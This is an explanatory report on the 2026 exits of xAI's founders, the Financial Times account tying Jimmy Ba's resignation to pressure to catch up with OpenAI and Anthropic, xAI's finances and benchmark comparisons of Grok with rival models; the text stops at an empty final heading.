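# The Financial Times report linking xAI's founder exits to pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic

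## What was xAI when its founders began to leave?

On 10 February 2026, the computer scientist Jimmy Ba announced that he was leaving xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. He was the sixth of its twelve founders to leave. The *Financial Times* reported that his resignation followed tensions in the technical team over Musk's demands for better models, as xAI tried to catch up with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

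xAI was not yet three years old. Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left three years later after a power struggle, as Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, recounted. He announced xAI on 12 July 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already in the market. On 2 February 2026, eight days before Ba's announcement, SpaceX bought the company. Musk renamed it SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October, but it was still xAI for the whole period in which the founders left.

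### The founding team

Eleven people started xAI with Musk, Gizmodo reported at the launch. In the company's announcement, *Understand the Universe* (2023), they said they had come from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory in London), OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Four months later, Beltran's *xAI org chart* (2023) in *Fortune* matched ten of the eleven to their former employers, often using their LinkedIn profiles.

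Seven founders had worked at Google or DeepMind. Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Guodong Zhang had been at DeepMind, and Babuschkin had also worked at OpenAI. Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu and Zihang Dai had been research scientists at Google, where Szegedy had spent nearly thirteen years. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, Greg Yang from Microsoft Research and Ross Nordeen from Tesla, where he had managed technical programmes. Ba, the one founder missing from Beltran's chart, teaches at the University of Toronto, according to The American Bazaar.

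xAI's founders were a strong group. Ba co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers during training. The Next Web (2026) called the paper the most cited in AI. Szegedy co-invented batch normalisation, which speeds up training by keeping the signals inside a network within a steady range. Other founders had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI or on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for writing programs.

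xAI also used these names to raise money. Mathews obtained a slide deck for prospective investors from the first half of 2024 that featured Kosic prominently as a founding member. He left about a month before xAI announced the resulting $6 billion round.

### What xAI made, and how

Grok is both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI released it in November 2023 and built it into X, Musk's social network, and later into Tesla cars. At the end of 2025, about 89 million people a month were using Grok's AI features, by SpaceX's own count in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

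A model of this kind gets its abilities in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over trillions of tokens to lower the average penalty, and an optimiser like Adam sets the size of each adjustment.

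The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it has gone through post-training. In this stage, engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. People judge the attempts, or automatic checks test whether, for example, a program runs or a sum is right. Reasoning, the field of Wu's team at xAI, belongs largely to this stage, in which the model learns to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A laboratory that is behind because its pretrained model is weak probably needs a new training run on a very large number of chips, whereas poor post-training on top of a good model is often quicker to fix.

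Coding agents depend heavily on post-training. A coding agent is a model that uses a computer to write software, run it, read the error messages and try again, often over many steps. OpenAI's is Codex and Anthropic's is Claude Code. *X-odus*, a *Fortune* report on the departures (Nolan, 2026), described both as established, popular competitors to xAI's Macrohard.

Macrohard, whose name is Musk's play on Microsoft, had a wider aim than either. Its agents were meant to do any work a person can do at a computer. SpaceX was still developing it in June 2026, and described the goal as "a fully AI-operated software company". *Musk's xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Irish Times, cited people familiar with an investor call who said xAI's leaders had named quickly building agents and other software as the company's core focus. Those products would feed into Macrohard,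 which would eventually power Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. By the turn of the year, xAI's plan therefore depended on a kind of product that developers already had in Codex and Claude Code.

The companions were a consumer product, animated chatbot characters such as Ani that people talk to for company or entertainment. Nolan named ChatGPT and smaller specialist firms like Character.ai as their competitors.

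### The merger and the money

SpaceX paid for xAI in shares, so xAI's shareholders, including staff, received SpaceX stock. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the valuations, $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, to unnamed people. The American Bazaar gave the same figures from documents that CNBC had cited. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is a weak guide to what an independent buyer would have paid for xAI. Still, it was close to the $230 billion valuation at which outside investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, had invested $20 billion in equity a few weeks earlier.

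The purchase included the social network X as well as the AI laboratory, because xAI had acquired X in March 2025. This makes every figure for xAI's finances harder to interpret.

The Irish Times published the best-known figures on xAI's finances on 9 January 2026, drawing on internal documents that Bloomberg had reviewed. xAI lost $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million in the three months to the end of September 2025, and it spent $7.8 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year. Much of the money went into data centres, above all the Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Reuters could not immediately verify the numbers, and xAI answered its request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies", RTÉ reported. The Irish Times and RTÉ give the same loss for the September quarter but date an earlier $1 billion loss differently. The Irish Times places it in the first quarter, and RTÉ places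 it in the three months before the September quarter.

As a rough check, SpaceX's June 2026 filing reported revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.36 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion for 2025 in its AI segment, which covers Grok, the computing business and X.

| | Bloomberg's documents | SpaceX's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July–September 2025, except cash spent (January–September) | All of 2025 |
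| Revenue | $107 million | $3,201 million |
| Loss | $1,460 million (net) | $6,355 million (operating) |
| Cash spent / capital spending | $7,800 million | $12,727 million |

The loss figures roughly agree. A quarter of $6.36 billion is $1.59 billion, a little above the leaked $1.46 billion, though an operating loss excludes interest and the segment includes X. The spending figures are also plausible. If they cover the same things, the $7.8 billion spent by September leaves about $4.9 billion for the last three months, when xAI was expanding in Memphis. The revenue figures differ more. Four quarters at $107 million would total less than half a billion dollars, so the leaked figure almost certainly excludes most of X's sales. It is a fair measure of the AI business's revenue, but not of the combined revenue of xAI and X after their merger.

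xAI was in no immediate danger of running out of cash. It had just raised the $20 billion, it was investing a little under $1 billion a month, and its executives told investors that they could go on spending aggressively. But it was missing its own targets. In June 2025 it had hoped for $500 million of revenue that year and by September it had booked a little over $200 million. Its loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation had reached $2.4 billion in nine months, when it had projected $2.2 billion for all twelve. It owed billions of dollars as well, and much of its revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

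SpaceX's shareholders took on that burden. SpaceX's rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025 on their own, but with the AI segment included, the combined company lost $2.6 billion. Musk had an obvious reason to want a model that more people would pay for, though none of this proves that he pressured his researchers.

### The first six to go

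| Founder | Left | Work at xAI | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | Infrastructure | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Research | Morph Labs by September 2025, later Math Inc |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer | His own venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Mathematician | Recovery from Lyme disease; informal adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Led the reasoning team | None given in Nolan's report |
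| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Led research and safety | None given in Nolan's report |

Most of the roles and dates come from Nolan's article, published the day after Ba's announcement, and a few need correcting or explaining. Nolan and Dataconomy both put Kosic's exit in mid-2024, but that is when the news came out, on 28 June. Mathews, who broke the news, found an April date on Kosic's LinkedIn profile, and OpenAI confirmed that he had rejoined, so April is the better date. Nolan also listed Kosic among five founders who had left "within the past year", which is wrong on either date. The five who had left in that time were Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba.

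The sources differ by a day on the last two departures. Nolan reported that Wu left on Monday 9 February and Ba on Tuesday the 10th, but Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* dated Wu's post to the 10th, and Dataconomy's copy of Ba's post is dated the 11th. Time zones probably explain the difference, since an evening post in California is dated the next day in Europe.

Yang's exit is the least clear-cut. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reported that he was stepping down after a diagnosis of Lyme disease and would stay on as an informal adviser, while The American Bazaar wrote only that he would scale back his involvement. Without Yang, five founders had left by 10 February. He connected his illness with the job, writing that he had noticed no symptoms until he pushed himself hard building xAI.

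After leaving xAI, Szegedy appeared as chief scientist of Morph Labs in TWIML AI's podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2 September 2025). By the time of a later episode, Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, he was at Math Inc. The hosts said he had left xAI to work on formal mathematics, which uses proofs that a computer can check line by line, though he may have had other motives too.

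xAI's first three founder exits were spread over sixteen months, and the next three came within three weeks. A dispute over xAI's models in early 2026 could have led Ba, and perhaps Wu, to leave. It cannot explain the earlier exit of Kosic, who left when the company had roughly a hundred employees and had released its first chatbot only five months before. xAI's engineers may always have been under pressure to catch up because the company started late, but that is a less specific claim than the one the *Financial Times* made about Ba.

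Reports in February 2026 usually said that half of xAI's founders had left. The Decoder (2026) and Nolan both gave the figure as six of twelve. The twelve include Musk, who owned the company and was very unlikely to resign. Of the eleven founders he had recruited, six had left, which was already more than half. Some later reports count from eleven, including Fortune's (2026) mid-March report that nine had gone. The five who remained with Musk on the evening of 10 February were Dai, Kroiss, Nordeen, Pohlen and Zhang, and all of them had left by the end of March.

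## What did the Financial Times report about Jimmy Ba's resignation?

The *Financial Times* reported Ba's exit at about the time he announced it. Newsquawk's *FT reports that Jimmy Ba will be the sixth member* (2026), a one-line alert for financial traders, went out at 12:43 a.m. on 11 February. If that is London time, it was the afternoon of 10 February in California. The words "will be" suggest that the newspaper had the story before Ba posted, though a headline is weak evidence.

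The Financial Times article is behind a paywall, but other outlets repeated parts of it. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) gives the shortest version, in one sentence. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that Ba's resignation followed tensions within xAI's technical team over demands to improve the performance of its models, as Musk pushed to catch up with rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters did not describe the newspaper's sources. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* and The Times of India's *Half of xAI's founding team has now left Elon Musk's company* repeated some of what the newspaper said about its sources, along with several more claims.

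| Claim | The newspaper's source | Outlets that relayed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tensions in the technical team | Unnamed sources, number not given | Reuters, The Daily Beast |
| Leaders had overpromised to Musk | Complaints from some staff | The Daily Beast, The Times of India |
| Musk was frustrated and was reviewing his leaders | Two people | The Daily Beast |
| Musk held a call with staff on Tuesday 10 February | One person | The Daily Beast, The Times of India |
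| Macrohard had fallen short of Musk's ambitions | Not given | The Times of India |
| The companions had missed their engagement targets | Not given | Nolan, The Times of India |
| More than half a dozen researchers had left in recent weeks | Not given | The Times of India |

The Daily Beast attributed the call to one source and the review of leaders to "two more", which means at least three people if taken literally. Only the tensions are linked to Ba's resignation, and that link depends on Reuters' wording, while the other claims are about xAI itself.

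### The company he left

The staff call took place on the day of Ba's announcement and the day after Wu's. The Times of India reported that the call was about changes in technical leadership, while The Daily Beast said it was about changes in leadership generally. Neither reported whether Musk spoke before or after Ba posted. If he spoke before, Ba's exit may have been one of the changes he wanted to discuss; otherwise, he may only have been reassuring people who had lost two senior managers in two days.

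Other details fit the claim that Musk was reviewing his leaders. The Times of India reported that Kroiss, one of the remaining founders, had been promoted to help steady the coding work. Musk was also making changes outside the team that trained the models. *Sixth xAI Co-Founder Exits Company Following Internal Tensions*, from the news site Arbiterz, listed Anthony Armstrong as the new chief financial officer and Jonathan Shulkin as the new chief revenue officer.

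The number of departing researchers is the easiest claim to check because several announced their exits publicly. Nolan counted at least six from employees' posts, including Hang Gao, a member of the technical staff. This count agrees well with the newspaper's "more than half a dozen" and does not depend on its sources. The Times of India added that the technical team was already small, so each loss mattered more. The count does not show why any of the researchers left.

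The claims about Macrohard and the companions are harder to assess because none of the outlets gave a figure for the internal standard that both products fell short of. Insiders said Macrohard had struggled to meet expectations, according to Arbiterz, but Musk wanted it to do any computer work that a person can do, and even a quite good coding agent could fall short of that. Without a benchmark score, a deadline or a number of users, an outsider cannot tell whether Macrohard was a poor product or an ordinary one that missed a very ambitious goal.

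According to Arbiterz, the companions had missed their engagement targets even though xAI had given them more resources and launched new characters. Nolan, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that this had left Musk frustrated. Engagement here presumably means how often and for how long people talked to characters such as Ani, which has little to do with matching Codex or Claude Code. If the newspaper was right about the companions, Musk had complaints that catching up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models would not have resolved.

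### Who overpromised?

The complaint about overpromising changes the story more than any other detail in the newspaper's account because it puts part of the blame on xAI's own leaders. The outlets that relayed the complaint disagree about what those leaders did.

The Daily Beast wrote that staff were frustrated with leaders who had promised Musk too much, and that Musk made heavy demands on the people below him. The Times of India wrote that leaders had set unrealistic expectations with Musk about model development. The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore also linked the complaint to promised technical developments. Arbiterz, which gave a similar account without naming the *Financial Times*, wrote that some staff felt leaders had overstated xAI's progress to Musk.

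Overstating progress is a more serious charge than overpromising, because it means misinforming the owner about what a model can already do, rather than being too optimistic about when it will match a rival's. The Daily Beast, The Times of India and Il Sole 24 Ore all described promises or expectations, so what the Financial Times printed was probably closer to a charge of overpromising.

TechCentral.ie's *Void of tech talent at Elon Musk's xAI* doesn't mention the leaders. According to the article, employees were concerned about Musk's own high expectations and "unreasonable demands". Its readers would conclude that staff blamed Musk, while readers of The Daily Beast would conclude that staff were also angry with the managers between them and Musk.

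These accounts can both be true, because one complaint can lead to the other. Suppose a leader tells Musk that a model will reach a certain level by a certain date. Musk plans around the date and presses for it, but the engineers who have to meet it did not choose it and may think it impossible. When they miss it, Musk is disappointed and starts to review the leaders who made the promise. The pressure to catch up is real in this case, but some of it reaches the engineers because their managers misjudged what the team could do.

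Ba was one of those managers. He oversaw research, safety and the company's business customers, and reported directly to Musk, according to The Times of India. Wu also reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Either man was well placed to make promises about xAI's models, but none of the outlets named anyone who had overpromised, so the complaint may have been about other people.

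The meaning of the resignation depends on who made the promises. If Ba did, he may have left with his staff angry at him and Musk disappointed in him. If other leaders did, he may have been among those struggling to meet targets he had never thought realistic.

Even if the complaint is accurate, Musk may be partly responsible. Employees have a reason to give fast forecasts when their boss dislikes slow ones, and Theo Wayt, who covers Musk for the technology news outlet The Information, described him as an extremely demanding boss. The promises at xAI may have been both a cause and a result of the pressure.

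### "Followed" and "triggered"

Reuters wrote that Ba's resignation "followed" tensions, which gives the order of events but not the cause. Ba also resigned eight days after the merger and one day after Wu's exit. Any of these could have influenced him, as could something no reporter knew about.

Reuters also placed the tensions within the technical team, which could mean a conflict between engineers and their managers or among the managers. It does not necessarily mean that Ba and Musk quarreled, although Musk's push to catch up was the background to the tensions. Reuters did not specify who was demanding better performance.

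Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* said the *Financial Times* had reported that tensions "triggered" Ba's resignation. The summary at the top of the article attributed both Ba's and Wu's exits to the tensions and internal restructuring, although Reuters had connected the tensions only with Ba's.

Outlook Business probably added the causal claim itself. The Financial Times may have used a stronger word than "followed", since Reuters was paraphrasing, but this seems unlikely. A source who knew why Ba had resigned would have been the most newsworthy thing in the article, and Reuters would have had every reason to mention it. The Daily Beast and The Times of India repeated far more of the report than Reuters did, and neither mentioned such a source. Nolan, who had also read the Financial Times account, wrote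 the next morning that the exact reasons for the departures were unclear.

If the tensions did cause Ba to leave, he may have tired of the demands, or Musk may have been unhappy with his results. Wayt describes both kinds of departure at Musk's companies, saying that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. According to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported in March that Musk had pushed out more founders because he was unhappy with the coding work, so it is a serious possibility that he wanted Ba gone.

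### What Ba and Wu wrote

Both men announced their exits on X and thanked Musk. Neither mentioned tensions, gave a reason for leaving, or described his next job in any detail.

Wu wrote that he would miss the people, the "warrooms" and the battles they had fought together. *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, an article based on interviews with current and former employees, used the same term for the intensive pushes Musk launched to speed up development. Wu also wrote that it was time for his next chapter, and that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", as The Times of India quoted him. This suggests he plans to start or join a small company, though he did not name one.

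In his post, Ba thanked his colleagues for "the grind" and promised to remain a friend of the team. According to The Decoder, he described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. He predicted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and the improved systems repeat the process, would probably begin within twelve months. He wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" and that 2026 would probably be the busiest and most consequential year for the future of the human species.

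The phrase about the gradient is a joke from Ba's own field. In training, the gradient shows which way to change each of a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and Adam, a training method Ba helped invent, uses it to make those changes. Ba apparently meant that he wanted to rethink his direction.

His timing is a little puzzling, because someone who expects AI to start improving itself within a year would usually want to be at a leading laboratory when it happens. He may have doubted that xAI would be the laboratory to do it, which would fit the newspaper's picture of a company struggling to catch up. But his post is also consistent with his wanting a rest or already having another project in mind.

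The friendly tone of the posts is weak evidence against the newspaper's account, because people who leave a company on bad terms often write friendly farewells too. Ba and Wu also had a financial reason to be polite, since as founders they probably held shares in xAI. The merger had just turned xAI shares into SpaceX shares, and Musk hoped to list SpaceX on the stock market as early as June.

We can learn even less from Ba's silence afterwards. Reuters asked him about the newspaper's report in a message on X and wrote that he "did not immediately respond". China Daily's Asian site had a copy of the Reuters story online by 15:07 on 11 February. If that is Hong Kong time and Newsquawk's alert carried London time, the copy was online within about six and a half hours of the alert, between late afternoon and late evening in California. Ba would have had only that evening to answer, on the day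 he resigned. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions about the departures either.

### What the anonymous sources could know

The Times of India repeated the phrase "person familiar with the matter" for the source on the staff call. That person might be an engineer at xAI, someone who had recently left, or an ally of Musk. The Financial Times reporters presumably knew who their sources were and could judge how much each had seen. Readers have to judge a claim by whether such a person could know it.

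A single source is reasonably good evidence for the staff call, because many employees could have confirmed it and xAI could easily have denied it if it had not happened. Accounts from two or three employees are enough to establish that some staff complained about overpromising, but not that most staff agreed. Nor do they establish that the complaint was fair, since an engineer who hears of a deadline from a manager may not know who proposed it.

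Musk had been deeply involved in xAI's daily work for about six months, according to *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*. He ran a huge group chat that was active at all hours, ordered changes to products and moved engineers between jobs, so ordinary employees, not just his closest associates, could see what frustrated him.

Only Ba and the people he confided in could know why he left, and none of the outlets attributed any claim to someone who had discussed the resignation with him. If ten anonymous engineers all described the same tensions, the tensions would be nearly certain, but their accounts still wouldn't establish why Ba resigned.

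The sources may also have had their own interests. With a share sale approaching, an ally of Musk would have preferred to blame xAI's delays on managers who were leaving or had left. An engineer who had missed a deadline might have preferred to blame the manager who promised it. The account of overpromising suits both of them, which does not make it false but is a reason to want independent evidence.

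### Reporting from other newsrooms

The outlets that repeated the *Financial Times*'s claims don't strengthen them, because they all rely on the same article, but three pieces of separate reporting add some support.

The oldest report is from September 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* described tensions between some xAI executives and Musk's closest advisers. Il Sole 24 Ore recalled that story after Ba's exit and wrote that many of the executives were angry about poor management and worried about the company's finances. So senior people at xAI were unhappy well before the merger, and their complaints then were not mainly about the quality of the models.

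*The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup* cites employees whose descriptions were closer to the newspaper's account. Several said Musk's involvement had changed how the company worked, with projects shifting quickly and leaders having less responsibility than before. One compared the atmosphere to a constant "fire drill". If leadership roles were shrinking, someone in Ba's position had a reason to leave even if he could tolerate the pressure. The employees' account supports the claim that xAI was a tense place, but it does not explain any particular resignation.

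The most relevant evidence came from The Information, where Wayt reported in the week before Wu and Ba resigned that Musk was dissatisfied with xAI's progress on Grok. Because that report came before the resignations, nobody could have invented the dissatisfaction afterwards to explain them. After both men left, Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that more senior staff might leave in the coming weeks. On The Information's daily programme on 11 February, he discussed what the exits signalled for the timing of xAI's next models.

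Wayt correctly predicted further exits, as the other five founders had all left by the end of March. This only modestly supports his explanation. He also wrote that jobs at Musk's companies are rarely stable, and executives were leaving Tesla in the same week, so someone who knew nothing about Grok might have made the same prediction. The Information and the *Financial Times* may also have spoken to some of the same people.

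Still, two newsrooms reported within about a week of each other that Musk was unhappy with xAI's progress, and one did so before there were any resignations to explain. His dissatisfaction is much better supported than any account of Ba's motives, but it is a poor measure of xAI's models because he was judging them against very ambitious goals. Outsiders could test Grok against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly.

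## How far behind OpenAI and Anthropic was xAI in February 2026?

On broad tests of ability, xAI's models were roughly six or seven months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic when Ba resigned. Grok was about level with them in side-by-side votes on chat answers. It was much further behind on long tasks that a model carries out on a computer, the kind of work Musk wanted Macrohard to do. xAI also had far fewer users than OpenAI and far less revenue than Anthropic.

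On 5 February, five days before Ba's announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI's main models then were Grok 4, from July 2025, and two later updates, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. LLMBase's *xAI Models* dates the next one, Grok 4.20, to 10 March. Ba and Wu had left by then, but xAI must have done much of the work on it while they were there, so its scores help to show whether xAI had a much stronger model nearly ready in February.

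### Model quality

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 came out in January 2026 and gives equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability, as The Decoder reported. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale.

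| Model | Developer | Released | Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 42 | 147.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 49 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 51 | 153.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 53 | 155.6 |

The 42 for Grok 4 is calculated from The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, which gave Grok 4.20 a score of 48, six points more than Grok 4. By the same method, gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026) implies a score of about 39 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026).

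Grok 4 scored seven points lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on the index and cost slightly more to run through it, at $1,574 compared with $1,510.

Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that trails another by *g* points is therefore about 12 × *g* / 14 months behind. By this estimate, Grok 4 is about two months behind Claude Opus 4.5, six months behind GPT-5.2 and seven months behind Claude Opus 4.6.

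Grok 4 was also seven months old. It had been close to the best models when it came out, and xAI had not released a much better one since. Scientific American reported at the launch that Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX as "long stuck in AI's second tier", which leaves out the short period when xAI led a respected index.

These estimates are rough. Epoch's range for Grok 4, 144.7 to 153.7, overlaps slightly with the range for Claude Opus 4.6, which starts at 152.3. Grok 4.1 may also have been better than Grok 4, but probably not by much, because Grok 4.3 Beta scored only 148.9 when it came out in April.

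xAI also had no model in preparation that would have closed the gap. In March, Grok 4.20 was nine points behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, just as far as Grok 4 had been behind GPT-5.2 in February. xAI was improving about as fast as its rivals. It rejoined the leading group only in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61.

### Where Grok was level or ahead

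The Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Elo system from chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, it should win a share of their contests equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

At the start of 2026, Grok 4.1 had a rating of 1,467 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,468, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives each developer's best rating in March: 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. By the rating formula, Anthropic's best model should have beaten xAI's in about 51% of contests, and xAI's should have beaten OpenAI's in about 52%, differences too small for most users to notice.

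Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI already had in February, also still ranked fairly high in April. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) lists it twelfth as of 8 April, between two versions of Claude Opus 4.5.

The Arena has collected millions of votes, but it is a narrow test. Most voters judge a single answer by what they can see, such as its tone, layout and apparent correctness, and few will run a long program to check it. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers can raise their ratings by trying several variants of a model and by training on data from the site, so a high rating may partly reflect practice at the Arena.

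Grok 4.20 did well on some tests that do not depend on votes. When it lacked the answer to a factual question, it avoided making one up 78% of the time, which The Decoder reported as a record. It scored 96.5% on τ²-Bench, which tests whether an agent can use tools and follow a company's rules while dealing with a customer. xAI also charged less than Anthropic, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

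### Coding agents

Coding agents have a harder job than writing a good answer, because they take dozens or hundreds of actions in a row and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and any mistake ruins the task, then over 100 steps the first finishes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its tasks and the second about 5%. Agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the difference is smaller in practice, but this compounding is why two models can have similar Arena scores and perform very differently as agents.

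METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, measures this ability with time horizons. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are. An agent usually finishes them much faster than a person.

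Grok 4's 50% time horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, according to the table in Wikipedia's *METR*. That was the longest of any model released by then, but GPT-5 beat it within a month with 2 hours 18 minutes. At 80% reliability, Grok 4's horizon was 15 minutes, shorter than the 21 minutes of two older models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A programmer who has to trust an agent with real code probably cares more about the 80% figure.

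By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability, about 2.7 times Grok 4's. METR measured the newest models, GPT-5.2 at about six and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve, on a new set of tasks. Switching tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% (METR, 2026), so nobody can simply convert Grok 4's old result to the new scale. METR published no figure for a later Grok model before Ba left, but it says it has limited capacity and skips some models, so the omission is not evidence that later Grok models were weak.

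SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair a described fault in a real software project. Claude Opus 4.5 led in February 2026 with 76.8%, and Stanford HAI's list of the ten best models, which went down to 70.8%, included no Grok. xAI's models may have scored lower, or the organisers may not have tested them, so the benchmark is less useful for measuring xAI's gap than its reputation suggests.

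On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that type commands into a computer, the gap was fairly small. Grok 4.20 solved 40.9% of the hard tasks in March. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 46% or 49% in February, depending on its settings.

The largest gap was on GDPval-AA, a set of 220 office tasks such as preparing presentations, analysing data and editing video. The models can browse the web and run commands, and Artificial Analysis compares their results to give each model an Elo rating. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,606, nearly 150 points above GPT-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026). In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Grok 4.20 at 1,179.

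If the scale stayed the same between February and April, Claude Opus 4.6 should have beaten Grok 4.20 in about 92% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2 should have beaten it in about 83%. On the Arena, the corresponding matchups were close to even. Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.3 at 1,500 at the end of April, so xAI could improve quickly on this kind of work once it had a better model.

### Macrohard and the companions

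Musk had announced Macrohard in August 2025, but in February outsiders could not test it directly, only the Grok models it would have used.

GDPval-AA is the best available substitute because it covers the ordinary computer work Macrohard was meant to do. A Macrohard built on Grok 4.20 would have started with a model that lost most comparisons with its rivals' models. Engineers can make up for some of this with better tools, such as ones that have the agent check its own work, but OpenAI and Anthropic were doing the same for Codex and Claude Code.

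Stanford HAI reported that the best agents' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on real operating systems, had risen from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already passed 61% in September 2025, a month after Musk announced Macrohard. However, OSWorld's tasks are much smaller than running a software company, so Musk's goal was well beyond even the best agents.

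The newspaper's claim about Macrohard is therefore easy to believe, and the project stalled in March.

There is less evidence on the companions. SpaceX's user count covers all of Grok's AI features, so it does not show how many people talked to Ani or how often they came back. The benchmarks above don't measure voice, personality or memory of earlier conversations, which a companion's success depends on.

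### Users and revenue

OpenAI's lead in users was much larger than its lead in model quality. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. That is nine times Grok's 89 million monthly users, and the true ratio was higher because a monthly count includes people who don't use the chatbot every week.

Grok's chat answers were about as popular as ChatGPT's in blind votes, so their quality can't explain most of that difference. ChatGPT came out a year before Grok, and many people never had a reason to switch. Musk could have demanded and received a better model without gaining many users.

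Anthropic's lead over xAI was in revenue, which came mainly from businesses and software developers. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $14 billion. That is about 33 times xAI's annual rate of about $430 million, based on its leaked revenue of $107 million for the third quarter of 2025. The figures are about five months apart, but even if xAI's sales had tripled in that time, Anthropic's would have been about eleven times as large.

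A better model might have helped xAI compete in coding. Developers can compare coding agents on their own work and switch to the one that finishes more of it, so xAI was probably losing sales because its agents were weak. Musk's focus on coding therefore made commercial sense, whatever one thinks of how he pursued it.

### Why computing capacity was not enough

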